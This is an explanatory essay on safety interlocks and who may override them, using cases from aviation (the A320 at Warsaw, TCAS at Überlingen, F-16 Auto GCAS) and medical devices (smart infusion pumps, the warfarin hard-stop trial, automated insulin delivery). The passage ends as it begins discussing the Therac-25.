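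After touchdown, an A320 slows with its wheel brakes, thrust reversers and ground spoilers, which are panels that rise from the wings to cut lift and press the wheels onto the runway. Deploying the spoilers or reversers in the air would be extremely dangerous. In 1991, a Lauda Air Boeing 767 crashed after a reverser deployed in flight, killing all 223 people aboard. To prevent such deployments, the A320 has a hard interlock that blocks both systems in flight, and automatic logic must lift it within moments of every landing.

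The logic allowed the reversers to deploy only when the shock absorbers on both main landing gear legs were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each. The ground spoilers could extend under the same condition, or when the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots. The crew could not override the lock-out.

The pilot banked slightly to the right against the crosswind, and the right landing gear leg touched first, 770 m along a 2,800 m runway. The airspeed was about 151 knots, compared with a normal speed of about 130 for the aircraft's weight, and the tailwind raised the ground speed to 170 knots. The bump made the crew think both legs were down. They tried the brakes, which did not respond, and the pilot called to his colleague for help. Four seconds after the first contact, they moved the reverser levers to full. The left leg touched properly nine seconds after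 the right, at 1,525 m, and the logic then released the spoilers and reversers. The brakes, which depended on wheel speed, took effect about four seconds after that. *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report* attributes the delay to the very light touchdown and to the left leg not being compressed enough for the computer to register a landing.

Only 1,275 m of wet runway remained. The aircraft ran off the end at 72 knots, struck an embankment 90 m further on and caught fire. The accident killed one passenger and the captain in the right-hand seat, who was checking the other pilot, and seriously injured 51 people.

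The Polish investigators identified the crew's decisions as the cause. The pilots had continued a fast, long landing in a tailwind above the limit, when they could still have climbed away and tried again. The investigators added that the aircraft's design had restricted the use of its braking systems, and that the manual contained too little information about how extra speed lengthens a landing.

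The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of the lock-out's effect. Between the left leg's contact and the end of the runway, the aircraft slowed from 154 to 72 knots over the ground, an average deceleration of about 1.9 m/s². The same deceleration from the right leg's contact at 770 m would have stopped it in about 1,990 m, some 40 m before the runway's end. That margin is too thin to show that earlier braking would have prevented the accident, but it suggests that the delay mattered a great deal. So did the long landing, since a touchdown 400 m earlier would have left room to stop even with the delay.

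The A320's logic was well designed by the standards of the reactor and the pallet, since it applied a fixed rule to a few physical measurements. The investigators found the aircraft serviceable, and the left shock absorber really was uncompressed. The fault was in treating "both legs carry 6,300 kg" as equivalent to "the aircraft has landed". Both are true soon after an ordinary touchdown, but at Warsaw the aircraft was fast and banked, so its wings still carried much of its weight after it had landed. The two required loads add up to about a fifth of the aircraft's 58,900 kg, and the spoilers, which would have shifted weight onto the wheels, could not extend until that weight was there. The condition therefore took longest to meet on a fast landing in a tailwind, when the aircraft most needed to brake.

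The designers had good reason to require both legs to indicate compression before the reversers unlock. Suppose, for illustration, that each leg's switch wrongly indicates compression once in a thousand flights, independently of the other. With both legs required, the reversers would unlock in the air about once in a million flights. Accepting either leg would have released them at 770 m at Warsaw, but it would also unlock them in the air about once in five hundred flights.

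An override switch might not have saved the landing either. The crew believed both legs were down, so before using the switch they would have had to work out, within nine seconds, that the lock-out was holding the spoilers back. A better lock-out condition needs no diagnosis from the crew. On current A320s, the spoilers rise partway when one leg is compressed and a pilot has selected reverse thrust. This reduces the lift and helps the second leg compress, which triggers full extension.

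## Who has final authority in the cockpit?

Final authority in the cockpit depends on the hazard. Pilots of a Boeing 777 can override its protective limits, while pilots of an Airbus normally cannot. Crews must follow a collision-avoidance command even if an air traffic controller has ordered the opposite. On the F-16 fighter, a computer takes the controls just before the aircraft would hit the ground, but the pilot can take them back.

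Because an aircraft in flight has no simple safe state, obeying a wrong automatic command can kill, just as overriding a correct one can. That changes the arithmetic used for the steam-heated vessel. Let *p* now be the probability that the automatic action is right, *H* the harm from overriding it when it is right, and *K* the harm from obeying it when it is wrong. Overriding does less expected damage only if

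*p* × *H* < (1 − *p*) × *K*.

If the two harms are equal, the pilot should override whenever the automatic action is more likely wrong than right. The required certainty is then 50%, compared with 99.9% at the vessel, and the decision depends on who is more likely to be right in the time available.

### Hard limits and soft limits

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. The computers can compare each command with the flight envelope, which is the range of speeds, attitudes and loads in which the aircraft flies safely. Airbus and Boeing disagree about what should happen when a pilot's command would take the aircraft outside that envelope.

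On an Airbus in normal law, the set of control rules that applies while its systems are working normally, the computers limit what the pilot can command. If the pilot pulls the sidestick fully back at high speed, the computers limit the aircraft to 2.5 g, two and a half times the force of gravity. At low speed, they let the same pull bring the wing close to a stall, where it would lose much of its lift, but no further. They also limit bank to 67 degrees, roughly the angle at which a level turn takes 2.5 g. These limits are hard interlocks. According to Airbus (2023), they survive any single failure, though some combinations of failures remove them.

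When a pilot banks a Boeing 777 beyond 35 degrees, an actuator turns the control wheel back with increasing force, but the pilot can still bank further by pushing harder than the actuator. Airways describes these tactile "soft stops", which come with visual and aural warnings.

*More on the difference between Airbus and Boeing control systems* (Marginal Revolution, 2013) gives the case for the Airbus design: a frightened pilot can pull as hard as possible without breaking the aircraft. Boeing's stated philosophy, quoted in Flight Deck Friend's *Boeing versus Airbus*, makes the pilot the final authority. The argument for this is that designers cannot foresee every emergency. In Aviation Today (1999), Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot and Air Line Pilots Association official, conceded that loads above 3.8 g might damage the structure, but said that hitting terrain would damage it more.

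At 130 m/s, about 250 knots, an airliner pulling 2.5 g gains roughly 65 m of height in three seconds, and one pulling 3.8 g gains about 120 m, ignoring lost speed and the time needed to pitch up. The extra height could be enough to clear a ridge. But lift grows with the square of speed, so a wing can produce 3.8 g only at nearly twice its stalling speed or more. At 1.3 times the stalling speed, typical of an approach to land, the wing stalls at about 1.7 g, before it can reach the 2.5 g limit. A pilot escaping terrain at that speed needs to hold the wing just short of the stall, which the Airbus computers do automatically.

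Critics of hard limits also point to a China Airlines Boeing 747 that rolled out of control over the Pacific in 1985 and fell about 30,000 feet. The recovery put about 5 g on the aircraft and badly damaged it, but the crew landed it. A 2.5 g cap might have prevented that recovery, though a cap on bank angle might have prevented the dive.

Airbus reports that accidents from loss of control in flight have fallen by 89% on the latest generations of airliners with envelope protection. The figure is weak evidence on whether hard limits are safer than soft ones, because Airbus includes Boeing's 777 and 787, which have soft limits, among the protected aircraft. Newer airliners also differ from older ones in many other ways. Marginal Revolution calls the difference between hard and soft limits relatively minor, since most crashes happen well inside the envelope.

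### How two aircraft agree on an escape

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a computer on each airliner that works independently of air traffic control. It sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude. The computer calculates the distance from the delay in the reply and the closing speed from successive replies. Every second, it divides the distance by the closing speed to get the time to the closest approach.

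The BFU, Germany's accident investigation bureau, gives the TCAS alert thresholds in its report on the Überlingen collision, *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). Above 20,000 feet, TCAS issues a traffic advisory 48 seconds before the closest approach if the predicted vertical gap is too small. This prepares the crew but does not call for a manoeuvre. At 35 seconds it issues a resolution advisory, a command to climb, descend or limit the vertical speed. The computer compares a climb with a descent and normally picks the one that gives more separation.

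The two computers also exchange their choices, so once one selects a climb, the other can select only a descent. If both select the same direction at once, a fixed rule based on their transponder addresses makes one of them reverse.

The design assumes that a pilot starts to respond within five seconds and accelerates vertically at a quarter of a g. The aircraft reaches the usual 1,500 feet per minute about three seconds later. With a 35-second warning, each aircraft climbs or descends about 700 feet before the closest approach, so if both obey, they pass about 1,400 feet apart.

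A controller has poorer information in those seconds. At Zurich in 2002, the radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds, and controllers received no automatic notice of resolution advisories. An instruction also takes time to speak and can send one aircraft in the same direction as the other.

### Überlingen, 2002: two orders in seven seconds

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 was carrying 60 passengers and nine crew from Moscow to Barcelona. A Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, and their paths crossed at right angles.

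One controller in Zurich was handling both aircraft. His colleague was resting, which management had tolerated for years, and he was moving between two workstations to guide in a delayed Airbus. Technical work had removed the visual conflict warning from his screen, and his telephone connections were not working. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried eleven times to call him. He had to order the Tupolev down by 21:33:49 to keep the required separation, but he did so a minute late.

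| Time | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 21:34:49 | Controller begins ordering a descent | Still level |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS commands a climb as the crew starts down | TCAS commands a descent, and the crew obeys |
| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats the order | Starting to descend |
| 21:35:10 | Still descending | TCAS commands a faster descent |
| 21:35:19 | Still descending | Crew reports the TCAS descent, but the controller does not hear it |
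| 21:35:24 | TCAS commands a faster climb | Still descending |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

In the Tupolev, the copilot, who had no official duty on this flight, said that TCAS was commanding a climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The discussion ended when the controller told them again to descend. He then told the crew that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left, and turned back to the delayed Airbus because he thought he had solved the problem. The two aircraft collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

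The Tupolev did not need to climb, because the Boeing's initial descent alone would have opened a gap of roughly 700 feet if the Tupolev had stayed level. The Tupolev also descended, which removed that separation. Manoeuvring against an advisory can therefore be worse than ignoring it, because it can cancel the separation the other aircraft creates as well as giving up the crew's own share.

The rules at the time gave the commander conflicting instructions. His operations manual called air traffic control the main means of avoiding collisions, but prohibited manoeuvres contrary to a TCAS advisory. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a "backup" to air traffic control, but told pilots to respond to advisories without delay. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) warned against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory in one document and left pilots their "best judgement and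 full authority" in another. European guidance from 1998, however, stated plainly that a pilot with conflicting orders should follow TCAS. The BFU listed both the crew's manoeuvre and the contradictory regulations among the causes. The crew had practised with TCAS only on the ground, without a simulator, and the investigators thought the commander might not have known that the other aircraft would normally receive the opposite command.

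ICAO changed its rules in November 2003 to give a resolution advisory precedence over a controller's instruction, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*. Japanese investigators had asked for the same change after a near-collision in 2001. OPSGROUP says a crew may disregard an advisory only if something more dangerous threatens the aircraft, such as terrain or a stall. IATA, the airlines' trade association, says crews must tell the controller immediately when an advisory takes them off their clearance, and return to the assigned level once the conflict is over.

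The rule has not stopped every crew from following the controller instead of TCAS. In 2011 two aircraft near Bern passed 50 feet apart vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally. One crew had first followed TCAS, then switched to the controller's instructions, according to a summary of the Swiss investigation that Squawk7777 (2013) posted on a pilots' forum.

### How often pilots obey

Pilots often fail to fly TCAS advisories correctly. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) of EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, used a year of radar data covering more than nine million flight hours in Europe's busiest airspace. They found 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds and compared each aircraft's vertical speed with the required one, leaving out a type for which the radar messages gave no target speed. They repeated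 the check at 12 seconds for advisories that lasted that long.

| Advisory | Followed at 8 s | Opposite at 8 s | Followed at 12 s | Opposite at 12 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 22% | 18% | 21% | 16% |
| Descend | 25% | 6% | 31% | 6% |
| Level off, usually from a descent | 42% | 41% | 68% | 15% |
| Level off, usually from a climb | 44% | 43% | 58% | 22% |
| All assessed | 38% | 34% | 55% | 17% |

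The remaining responses were too weak or excessive. The eight-second test is strict, because a level aircraft flown exactly as the design assumes needs 8.1 seconds to reach the required descent rate. Many of the "opposite" responses to level-off commands were probably late rather than contrary, since their share fell by half or more at 12 seconds. Lateness doesn't explain the results for climb commands, where compliance hardly changed at 12 seconds. Michalski and Drozdowski also used a more lenient method that allowed for reaction time, and still concluded that pilots frequently flew climb and descend advisories incorrectly.

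Pilots give a more favourable account. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Not Followed* summarises a survey of 3,800 pilots, in which crews had not followed 15% of advisories, most often because they could see the other aircraft. This reason should apply most often at low altitude, where aircraft are closer and slower. But in the radar data, crews met the eight-second standard for only 4 of 28 climb advisories above 29,000 feet, so sightings explain only part of the problem. Fortune (2015) reported an earlier EUROCONTROL study of more than 800 flights, in which about 25% of pilots failed to take the correct action.

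The danger this creates is harder to measure. In 84% of the encounters in the radar study, only one aircraft received an advisory, so most did not involve two coordinated manoeuvres as at Überlingen. Vertical separation was still larger when pilots complied. A separate EUROCONTROL review of 90 losses of separation rated seven as most severe. In two of those, a crew had failed to follow an advisory, and only luck prevented a collision.

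Training can help. The *TCAS RA Survey* found that pilots who had practised responding to advisories without advance warning tended to react better in flight. Airbus went further and let the autopilot fly the manoeuvre on the A380 and A350, partly because it feared slow or incorrect reactions, according to 50 Sky Shades. With the autopilot engaged, the aircraft follows TCAS commands to climb or descend without any action by the pilot, who can still disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand. Airbus also describes a function that reduces the number of advisories in congested airspace. This matters because about two-thirds of the advisories in the radar study were level-off commands, typically triggered when an aircraft climbed or descended quickly towards an assigned level next to another aircraft's.

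### The F-16's last-second recovery

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of the aircraft from the pilot. It uses GPS and a digital terrain map to compare the aircraft's projected path with the ground ahead, and starts a recovery at what the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) calls "the last instant". The aircraft rolls upright and pulls up at about 5 g. Asia Times reports that the system returns control to the pilot once the aircraft reaches a safe altitude.

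Developers of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) for fighter jets ranked three design rules in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Preventing a crash comes last because a needless recovery can be dangerous, for instance near another aircraft. Fighter pilots also fly close to the ground on purpose, so a system that often interrupted them would give them a reason to switch it off, just as spurious trips give plant operators a reason to switch off interlocks.

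The second rule is why the system waits so long. An F-16 diving at 30 degrees and 250 m/s loses 125 m of height each second. If its wings are already level, it needs about 215 m to stop the descent with a 5 g pull. If the system acts at 265 m, it leaves a margin of 50 m. A pilot who noticed the ground only then and took two seconds to react would have 15 m left for a 215 m recovery. An alert pilot would have pulled up earlier, so the system rarely interferes with alert pilots.

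Pilots can still override the system, according to Defence Blog. The system protects pilots who are distracted or unconscious, and an unconscious pilot cannot use the override. A conscious pilot may know something the terrain map does not show, or may recognise that the aircraft's position data are wrong. Keeping the override therefore reduces this protection only slightly.

During development, the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system made 1,670 recoveries over 103 test flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command, the Air Force's combat arm. If those tests represented real emergencies, the failure rate would be below about one in 560 with 95% confidence. By 2016 the Air Force had installed the system on more than 600 F-16s and credited it with four saves. A later, undated count by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, reproduced by Defence Blog, lists ten pilots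 and nine F-16s saved. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows that Air Force technicians were still maintaining the system in March 2026, so the total may be higher now. These counts omit any crashes the system failed to prevent, so they can't be used to calculate its success rate in service.

### Why the order of authority differs

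Whether a person can carry out the protective action depends on the time available. Auto GCAS acts when the aircraft has too little height left for a pilot to react in time. TCAS gives a crew about 35 seconds, and an eight-second response still leaves room to separate the aircraft. Pilots should therefore be able to fly TCAS manoeuvres by hand, but the compliance figures are a reason to let the autopilot fly them where it is available.

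The command based on better information should prevail. A TCAS command takes priority over a controller's instruction because it uses newer data and is coordinated with the other aircraft, but a terrain warning takes priority over TCAS, which does not account for terrain. Envelope protection is harder to rank because the computers measure how close the wing is to its limits, while the pilot can see the mountain. Each manufacturer has prioritized different parts of this information.

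Even very reliable automation lets the pilot retake control because an aircraft in flight has no simple safe state. A plant interlock can hold a valve shut for hours while people look for the fault. TCAS and Auto GCAS resolve one danger within seconds or minutes, and the pilot still has to fly the aircraft afterward.

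## Which limits may clinicians override in medical devices?

Clinicians can usually override a device's soft limits by confirming the dose they entered. With a hard limit, they must either change the dose or stop using the software that enforces the limit. Deciding which limits should be hard is difficult because a patient, like an aircraft in flight, often has no simple safe state, and withholding a drug can kill as well as giving too much of it.

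### Soft and hard limits on an infusion pump

An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. A smart pump also checks that rate against a drug library, where the hospital stores standard concentrations and dose limits. Suppose a doctor orders morphine at 1.5 mg per hour, and the library has a soft maximum of 3 and a hard maximum of 10 (the numbers are invented). A nurse who types 5.1 by mistake gets a warning, but can confirm the rate and start the infusion. A nurse who misses the decimal point and types 15 cannot start it. Typing 2.5 produces no alert, because it could be the right dose for another patient.

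Such limits catch gross errors better than small ones because they must allow any dose a patient might reasonably need. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*, a study of pump records from 2014 to 2016, found attempts to run drugs such as fentanyl, morphine and insulin at 5 to 24 times the maximum dose.

Hospitals can test their limits before relying on them. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* describes how researchers did this for a neonatal intensive care unit, where 21 of 601 reported medication errors involved a wrong infusion rate. They turned those errors into test cases, such as rates two, five and ten times too high and mix-ups between drugs, and programmed pumps for two imaginary babies, weighing 1 kg and 3.5 kg, to see which entries set off an alert. The two weights matter because, for a drug dosed by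 weight, the correct rate for the larger baby is a 3.5-fold overdose for the smaller one.

Clinicians can bypass even the hard limits on an infusion pump. A clinician who meets a hard limit can reprogram the infusion or stop using the dose-checking software, according to Souza, Mourad and colleagues (2026) in *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*. In basic mode, the pump runs outside the drug library, so a single selection bypasses every limit for that infusion. Staff may do this when they find the limits too tight. *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System*, a review, cites a hospital where departments outside intensive care bypassed the library 34% of the time. The hospital found some of its limits too restrictive and changed them.

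### How often clinicians override the alerts

Souza and colleagues, who work for the pump maker Baxter, analysed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. Clinicians ran about 542,000 (4%) of them in basic mode. For the rest, the pumps recorded three kinds of alert, including one for a large single change to a running infusion's rate.

| Alert | Alerts per 100 infusions | Overridden | "Good catches" |
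|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 2.5 | Not possible | 289,650 |
| Soft limit | 10.6 | 92.9% | 80,647 |
| Large rate change | 20.3 | 97.8% | 55,601 |

An override rate of 93% could be close to correct. Suppose one infusion in 200 contains an error large enough to cross a soft limit. The pumps give about 21 soft-limit alerts per 200 infusions, so only one alert in 21 would concern a real error. Clinicians who corrected that error and overrode the other 20 alerts would have an override rate of 95%. Clinicians who overrode nearly every alert without reading it could have the same rate, but they would miss almost every error.

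Telling these two groups apart requires comparing the overridden doses with the prescriptions and the patients' conditions. Souza and colleagues had only anonymous totals, so they could not judge what share of the overrides was appropriate. They think many of the alerts were clinically expected, for instance when a nurse raises a dose in steps. They also warn that frequent alerts of this kind can lead staff to ignore the important ones.

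The "good catches" in the table need similar caution. For soft limits, a good catch is an alert after which the clinician changed the programmed dose. For hard limits, the analysis counts every alert as a good catch, because clinicians cannot override them. An alert that blocked a dose the patient needed would therefore also count as a good catch.

The neonatal study also examined individual hard stops. Clinicians overrode 8,075 of 10,168 soft-maximum alerts (79%) and cancelled or reprogrammed the rest. The pumps blocked all 160 of their attempts to exceed a hard maximum. The researchers reviewed 20 of these attempts, and 15 were real discrepancies. The other five may have been attempts to prime the pump quickly (fill the tubing with fluid, normally before connecting it to the patient). With only 20 cases, the true share of real discrepancies could plausibly be anywhere from about half to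 nine-tenths. Still, most of the stops seem to have caught mistakes, and blocking the other attempts probably did little harm.

### A hard stop that delayed treatment

Hospitals also put hard stops in the computer systems that doctors use to order drugs. Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, describe a randomised trial of one at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals. They and their colleagues had published the trial in 2010. The alert concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed.

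The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians, most of them resident physicians, to two groups. In the control group, pharmacists followed their normal practice of phoning the clinician to warn of the risk. In the other group, the computer blocked the order and displayed a message prohibiting the combination unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic.

The researchers called this a "nearly" hard stop because clinicians could bypass it in two ways. They could phone the pharmacist or enter in the alert window that the antibiotic was meant to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly affects people with weakened immune systems. Clinicians used the second method for only seven alerts.

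The desired response was not to reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians in the hard-stop group responded this way to 57.2% of 194 alerts. Those in the control group did so on 13.5% of the 148 occasions when an alert would have appeared. Strom and Schinnar report that the hard-stop group was 88% less likely to reorder the drug, but that figure is a reduction in the odds. The share of orders that clinicians reordered was 42.8% in the hard-stop group, about half the control group's 86.5%. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined, although the two groups still differed at the end.

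The researchers also checked every month for patients whose treatment the alert had disrupted, and they found four. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not receive it as a preventive treatment. The other two received their warfarin late, one by a day and one by three days. The university's research ethics board then ended the trial early. Before the trial, the board had been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether withholding it from the control group was ethical.

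Accounts differ on whether the alert harmed anyone. According to Penn Medicine, none of the four patients was harmed, and their records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. But Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom saying that the stop "actually hurt people". The two statements are compatible if exposing a patient to an unnecessary risk counts as harm. Even if one patient goes three days without warfarin unharmed, an ethics board cannot assume that the next one will.

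The trial did not show whether the alert did more good than harm, because nobody measured how many bleeds it prevented. The alerts in the hard-stop group involved 52 patients. If the four delays were among them, treatment was delayed for about one patient in thirteen. Suppose that one in fifty patients who take both drugs has a serious bleed (an invented figure). Even if the alert had kept the other 48 patients off the combination, it would have prevented about one bleed while delaying treatment for four patients.

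The wording of the alert may have contributed to the warfarin delays. A clinician who ordered warfarin for a patient already on the antibiotic saw an instruction to stop the antibiotic first. The alert included instructions for urgent need only when the blocked drug was the antibiotic. A clinician whose patient needed both drugs at once would have had to know already that a call to the pharmacist could release the warfarin too.

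### What an insulin algorithm may change

Automated insulin delivery goes further than either kind of alert, because software chooses and delivers each dose without human approval. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. They need a steady background supply (basal insulin) and extra doses (boluses) for meals and high readings. Too much insulin can cause unconsciousness or death from low glucose, and too little can lead to diabetic ketoacidosis, in which acids build up in the blood. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first controller of this type in 2019, it warned that incorrect delivery could cause both, according to MobiHealthNews.

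FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers insulin systems, ventilators, anaesthesia machines and other devices that adjust treatment based on measurements of the patient. Each has a sensor, a control algorithm and an actuator that delivers the treatment, such as a pump. These parts correspond to the transmitter, controller and steam valve on the pressure vessel, but a patient responds less predictably than the vessel. The same dose can have different effects on two people, or on one person before and after exercise.

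On the MiniMed 780G pump, the user chooses a glucose target of 100, 110 or 120 mg/dL. According to MiniMed's *SmartGuard technology*, the algorithm adjusts basal insulin every five minutes. It adds correction doses if basal delivery has reached its maximum and glucose is still above 120 mg/dL. The user enters meal doses, but the algorithm can slightly reduce a dose if it predicts that the dose will cause low glucose within four hours. This limits the user's command, much as an Airbus limits a pilot's sidestick command.

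The Omnipod 5, a pump worn on the skin, also adapts to its user. It starts from the basal programme the user has set. According to Omnipod, after 48 hours of delivery history the algorithm switches to a basal rate it calculates itself, which it updates with each new pump.

An algorithm that doses insulin every five minutes needs a limit that accounts for the insulin it has already given. Suppose one unit lowers a user's glucose by 50 mg/dL, and the sensor reads 200 when the target is 100. Two units are enough, but they may take an hour to show much effect. An algorithm that used only the current reading would give two units twelve times in that hour, a total of 24 units, and could kill the user. FDA therefore suggests that designers consider limiting the total dose over time, including insulin the body has not yet responded to. It also suggests upper and lower limits on delivery and limits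 on how fast the dose may change. Its example for an anaesthesia machine is a controller that should never supply less than 21% oxygen, the level in ordinary air.

The amount of insulin in the pump offers no such protection. Insulet's *Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System Technical User Guide* (2025) lists a capacity of 200 units for the pod and a minimum fill of 85. FDA has approved the system for children as young as two, who may need only a few units a day.

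FDA's guidance is not binding, but the special controls in its *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) are legal conditions for selling this type of insulin controller. Unless FDA accepts an alternative, a controller may work only with glucose sensors and pumps that FDA has cleared for this use. It must operate safely when it receives data outside the specified range, and must record its commands, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections. The special controls contain no numerical dose limit and no rule on who may overrule the algorithm. The maker proposes both and has to convince FDA, with clinical data and a study of how people use the device, that the design is safe.

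FDA's *Product Classification* also includes a narrower type of controller, which can only suspend insulin and later resume it. Such a controller can cause harm by withholding insulin for too long, but it cannot give an extra dose. FDA's *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026) shows that the agency still used the same special controls in February 2026, when it cleared MiniMed's software for predicting low glucose.

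### What the user can overrule, and when control returns

Users can stop the insulin or turn off the automation. A MiniMed user can halt all basal and bolus delivery with a single command, according to MiniMed (2026). An Omnipod user can switch to Manual Mode, in which the pump follows the user's programme. This is the right response when the sensor reading does not match how the user feels, because a falsely high reading can make the algorithm deliver a dangerous amount of insulin.

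The algorithm also has to give up control when it lacks information. FDA calls the state a device enters after detecting a fault its fallback mode. The special controls require makers to show that treatment stays safe when the controller loses contact with the sensor or pump, and when contact returns. Stopping insulin would be safe only briefly, because glucose would rise. Continuing the last dose could be worse if the algorithm had just increased it.

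The Omnipod 5 insulin pump enters a limited mode after 20 minutes without sensor data, according to Innolitics, a consultancy that publishes summaries of FDA clearances. In this mode, the pump delivers no more than the basal rate in the user's preset programme, even if the algorithm has learned a higher one. Suppose the programme gives 0.8 units an hour, and the algorithm had raised delivery to 2 units an hour because glucose was high. When limited mode starts, delivery drops to 0.8 units an hour or less. The user's glucose may stay high for a few hours, but a sleeping user will not keep receiving 2 units an hour after glucose has returned to normal.

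Without sensor readings, the MiniMed 780G bases basal delivery on past insulin use for up to four hours and then leaves automated control, according to MiniMed's *Returning to SmartGuard feature*. Automated control also ends if the user turns it off, disconnects the sensor's transmitter, or suspends all insulin for four hours.

The two systems also return to automation differently. The Omnipod 5 resumes full automation as soon as a valid sensor reading arrives. After the MiniMed pump exits automation, it shows the user what to do before automation can resume, such as entering a blood glucose reading. In interlock terms, the MiniMed exit can latch, meaning it lasts until a person resets it, unlike the Omnipod's limited mode. Automatic return suits brief signal losses, because requiring a manual reset each time would wake users repeatedly. After a long gap, a manual reset provides a fresh measurement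 but leaves the user without automation until someone responds.

A third approach in FDA's guidance deals with treatment that the device did not give. If a user injected five units of insulin by syringe while the automation was off, the algorithm would have no record of the dose and might treat the same high glucose twice. FDA therefore says that before a device resumes automatic control, it should prompt the user to enter any treatment they gave in the meantime.

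FDA recommends that a fallback mode not impede a user who wants to take over. It also tells designers to consider how long the user needs to react, which could be hours for someone asleep. Even when awake, users may be slow to notice a problem, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to trust automated information without checking it. A closed loop can also hide a patient's decline. For example, if a machine keeps raising a drug dose to hold blood pressure steady, the pressure alarm stays silent. FDA therefore recommends showing clinicians how much of the drug the device has delivered, with alarms if necessary.

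Designers have to decide how often to interrupt the user. The version of the Omnipod 5 cleared in December 2025 (FDA, 2025, reproduced by Innolitics) relies slightly more on automation, because users can now stay in Automated Mode after acknowledging one of its alerts. It also lowers the minimum glucose target from 110 to 100 mg/dL, which leaves less room before glucose becomes too low. The maker, Insulet, supported the new target by comparing simulated results at 100 with real-world results at 110. This is weaker evidence than a trial in patients, particularly for rare events such as severe low glucose.

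In its 2023 guidance, FDA gives no specific recommendations on machine learning. It asks manufacturers to discuss such designs with the agency and to describe the model, its training and the patients the data came from. In a cover note, FDA now tells manufacturers to check the guidance against its revised quality rules, which took effect in February 2026.

### Does medicine need more human override than a plant?

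The usual argument for always allowing clinicians to overrule a device is that a plant can shut down and wait, while a patient gets worse without treatment. The best evidence for this view is the Pennsylvania trial, in which the alert blocked a dangerous drug combination as intended, but patients went without drugs they needed.

But the argument depends on what the limit withholds. The warfarin alert withheld an entire drug, while a pump's hard maximum withholds only the part of the dose above it. If the nurse who typed 15 mg of morphine corrects it to 1.5, the patient gets the right treatment after a few seconds' delay. Even a patient who needed 15 mg could receive 10 while the nurse called a doctor or pharmacist.

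The calculation used for pilots gives the same result here, where *H* is the harm from a mistaken dose and *K* is the harm from blocking a dose the patient needs. If 15 in 20 blocked doses are mistakes, as in the small neonatal review, and clinicians would confirm all 20 under a soft limit, a hard limit does less expected harm unless *K* is more than three times *H*. For a tenfold overdose of morphine, *H* could be death, while *K* is a short period on the maximum dose. For the warfarin alert, *K* was up to three days without a necessary drug, and *H* was only a higher risk of bleeding.

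How long a patient can safely go without treatment also matters. A radiotherapy machine can usually stop its beam with little harm, because staff can resume the treatment later. The Therac-25, which gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, would have done far less harm by stopping. Pausing insulin is safe for a while and may save the life of someone whose glucose is falling, but it becomes dangerous after many hours. In some plants, designers likewise keep cooling water running during a trip because the reaction in the vessel still needs it, which is close to what the Omnipod does with basal insulin.

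Medicine therefore needs a quick route to treatment more than it needs a general right of override. A soft limit provides that route, but clinicians confirm the order anyway after more than nine in ten soft-limit alerts, so it stops few errors. A hard limit with a pharmacist on call involves a second person in the decision, as a plant's bypass permit does. The Pennsylvania hospitals had such a pharmacist, but patients still waited up to three days for treatment because the clinician had to remember to contact the pharmacist. A hospital could avoid relying on the clinician's memory by having the system notify the pharmacist of any blocked order that nobody has replaced or cancelled within an hour.

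## What should a fault code say, and who may clear it?

A fault code should identify what has gone wrong, whether the measurement is still usable, and what must happen before the equipment restarts. Who may clear it should depend on the worst fault that could have produced it. An operator can clear a code for high pressure once the pressure has fallen, but a failed sensor needs a test, and a fault with no known cause needs a diagnosis. The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine lacked these distinctions. It stopped during its overdoses, but the screen showed no sign of danger, and operators could restart the machine with one key.

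### The key that dismissed an overdose

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) designed the Therac-25 to treat tumours with either electrons or X-rays. For X-rays, the machine uses an electron beam about 100 times stronger than for electron treatment, and a turntable moves a metal target and a filter into the beam's path. If the turntable is in the wrong position, the strong beam can reach the patient directly. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that AECL decided not to duplicate all of the earlier Therac-20's mechanical interlocks and independent protective circuits in the Therac-25, and relied more on software.

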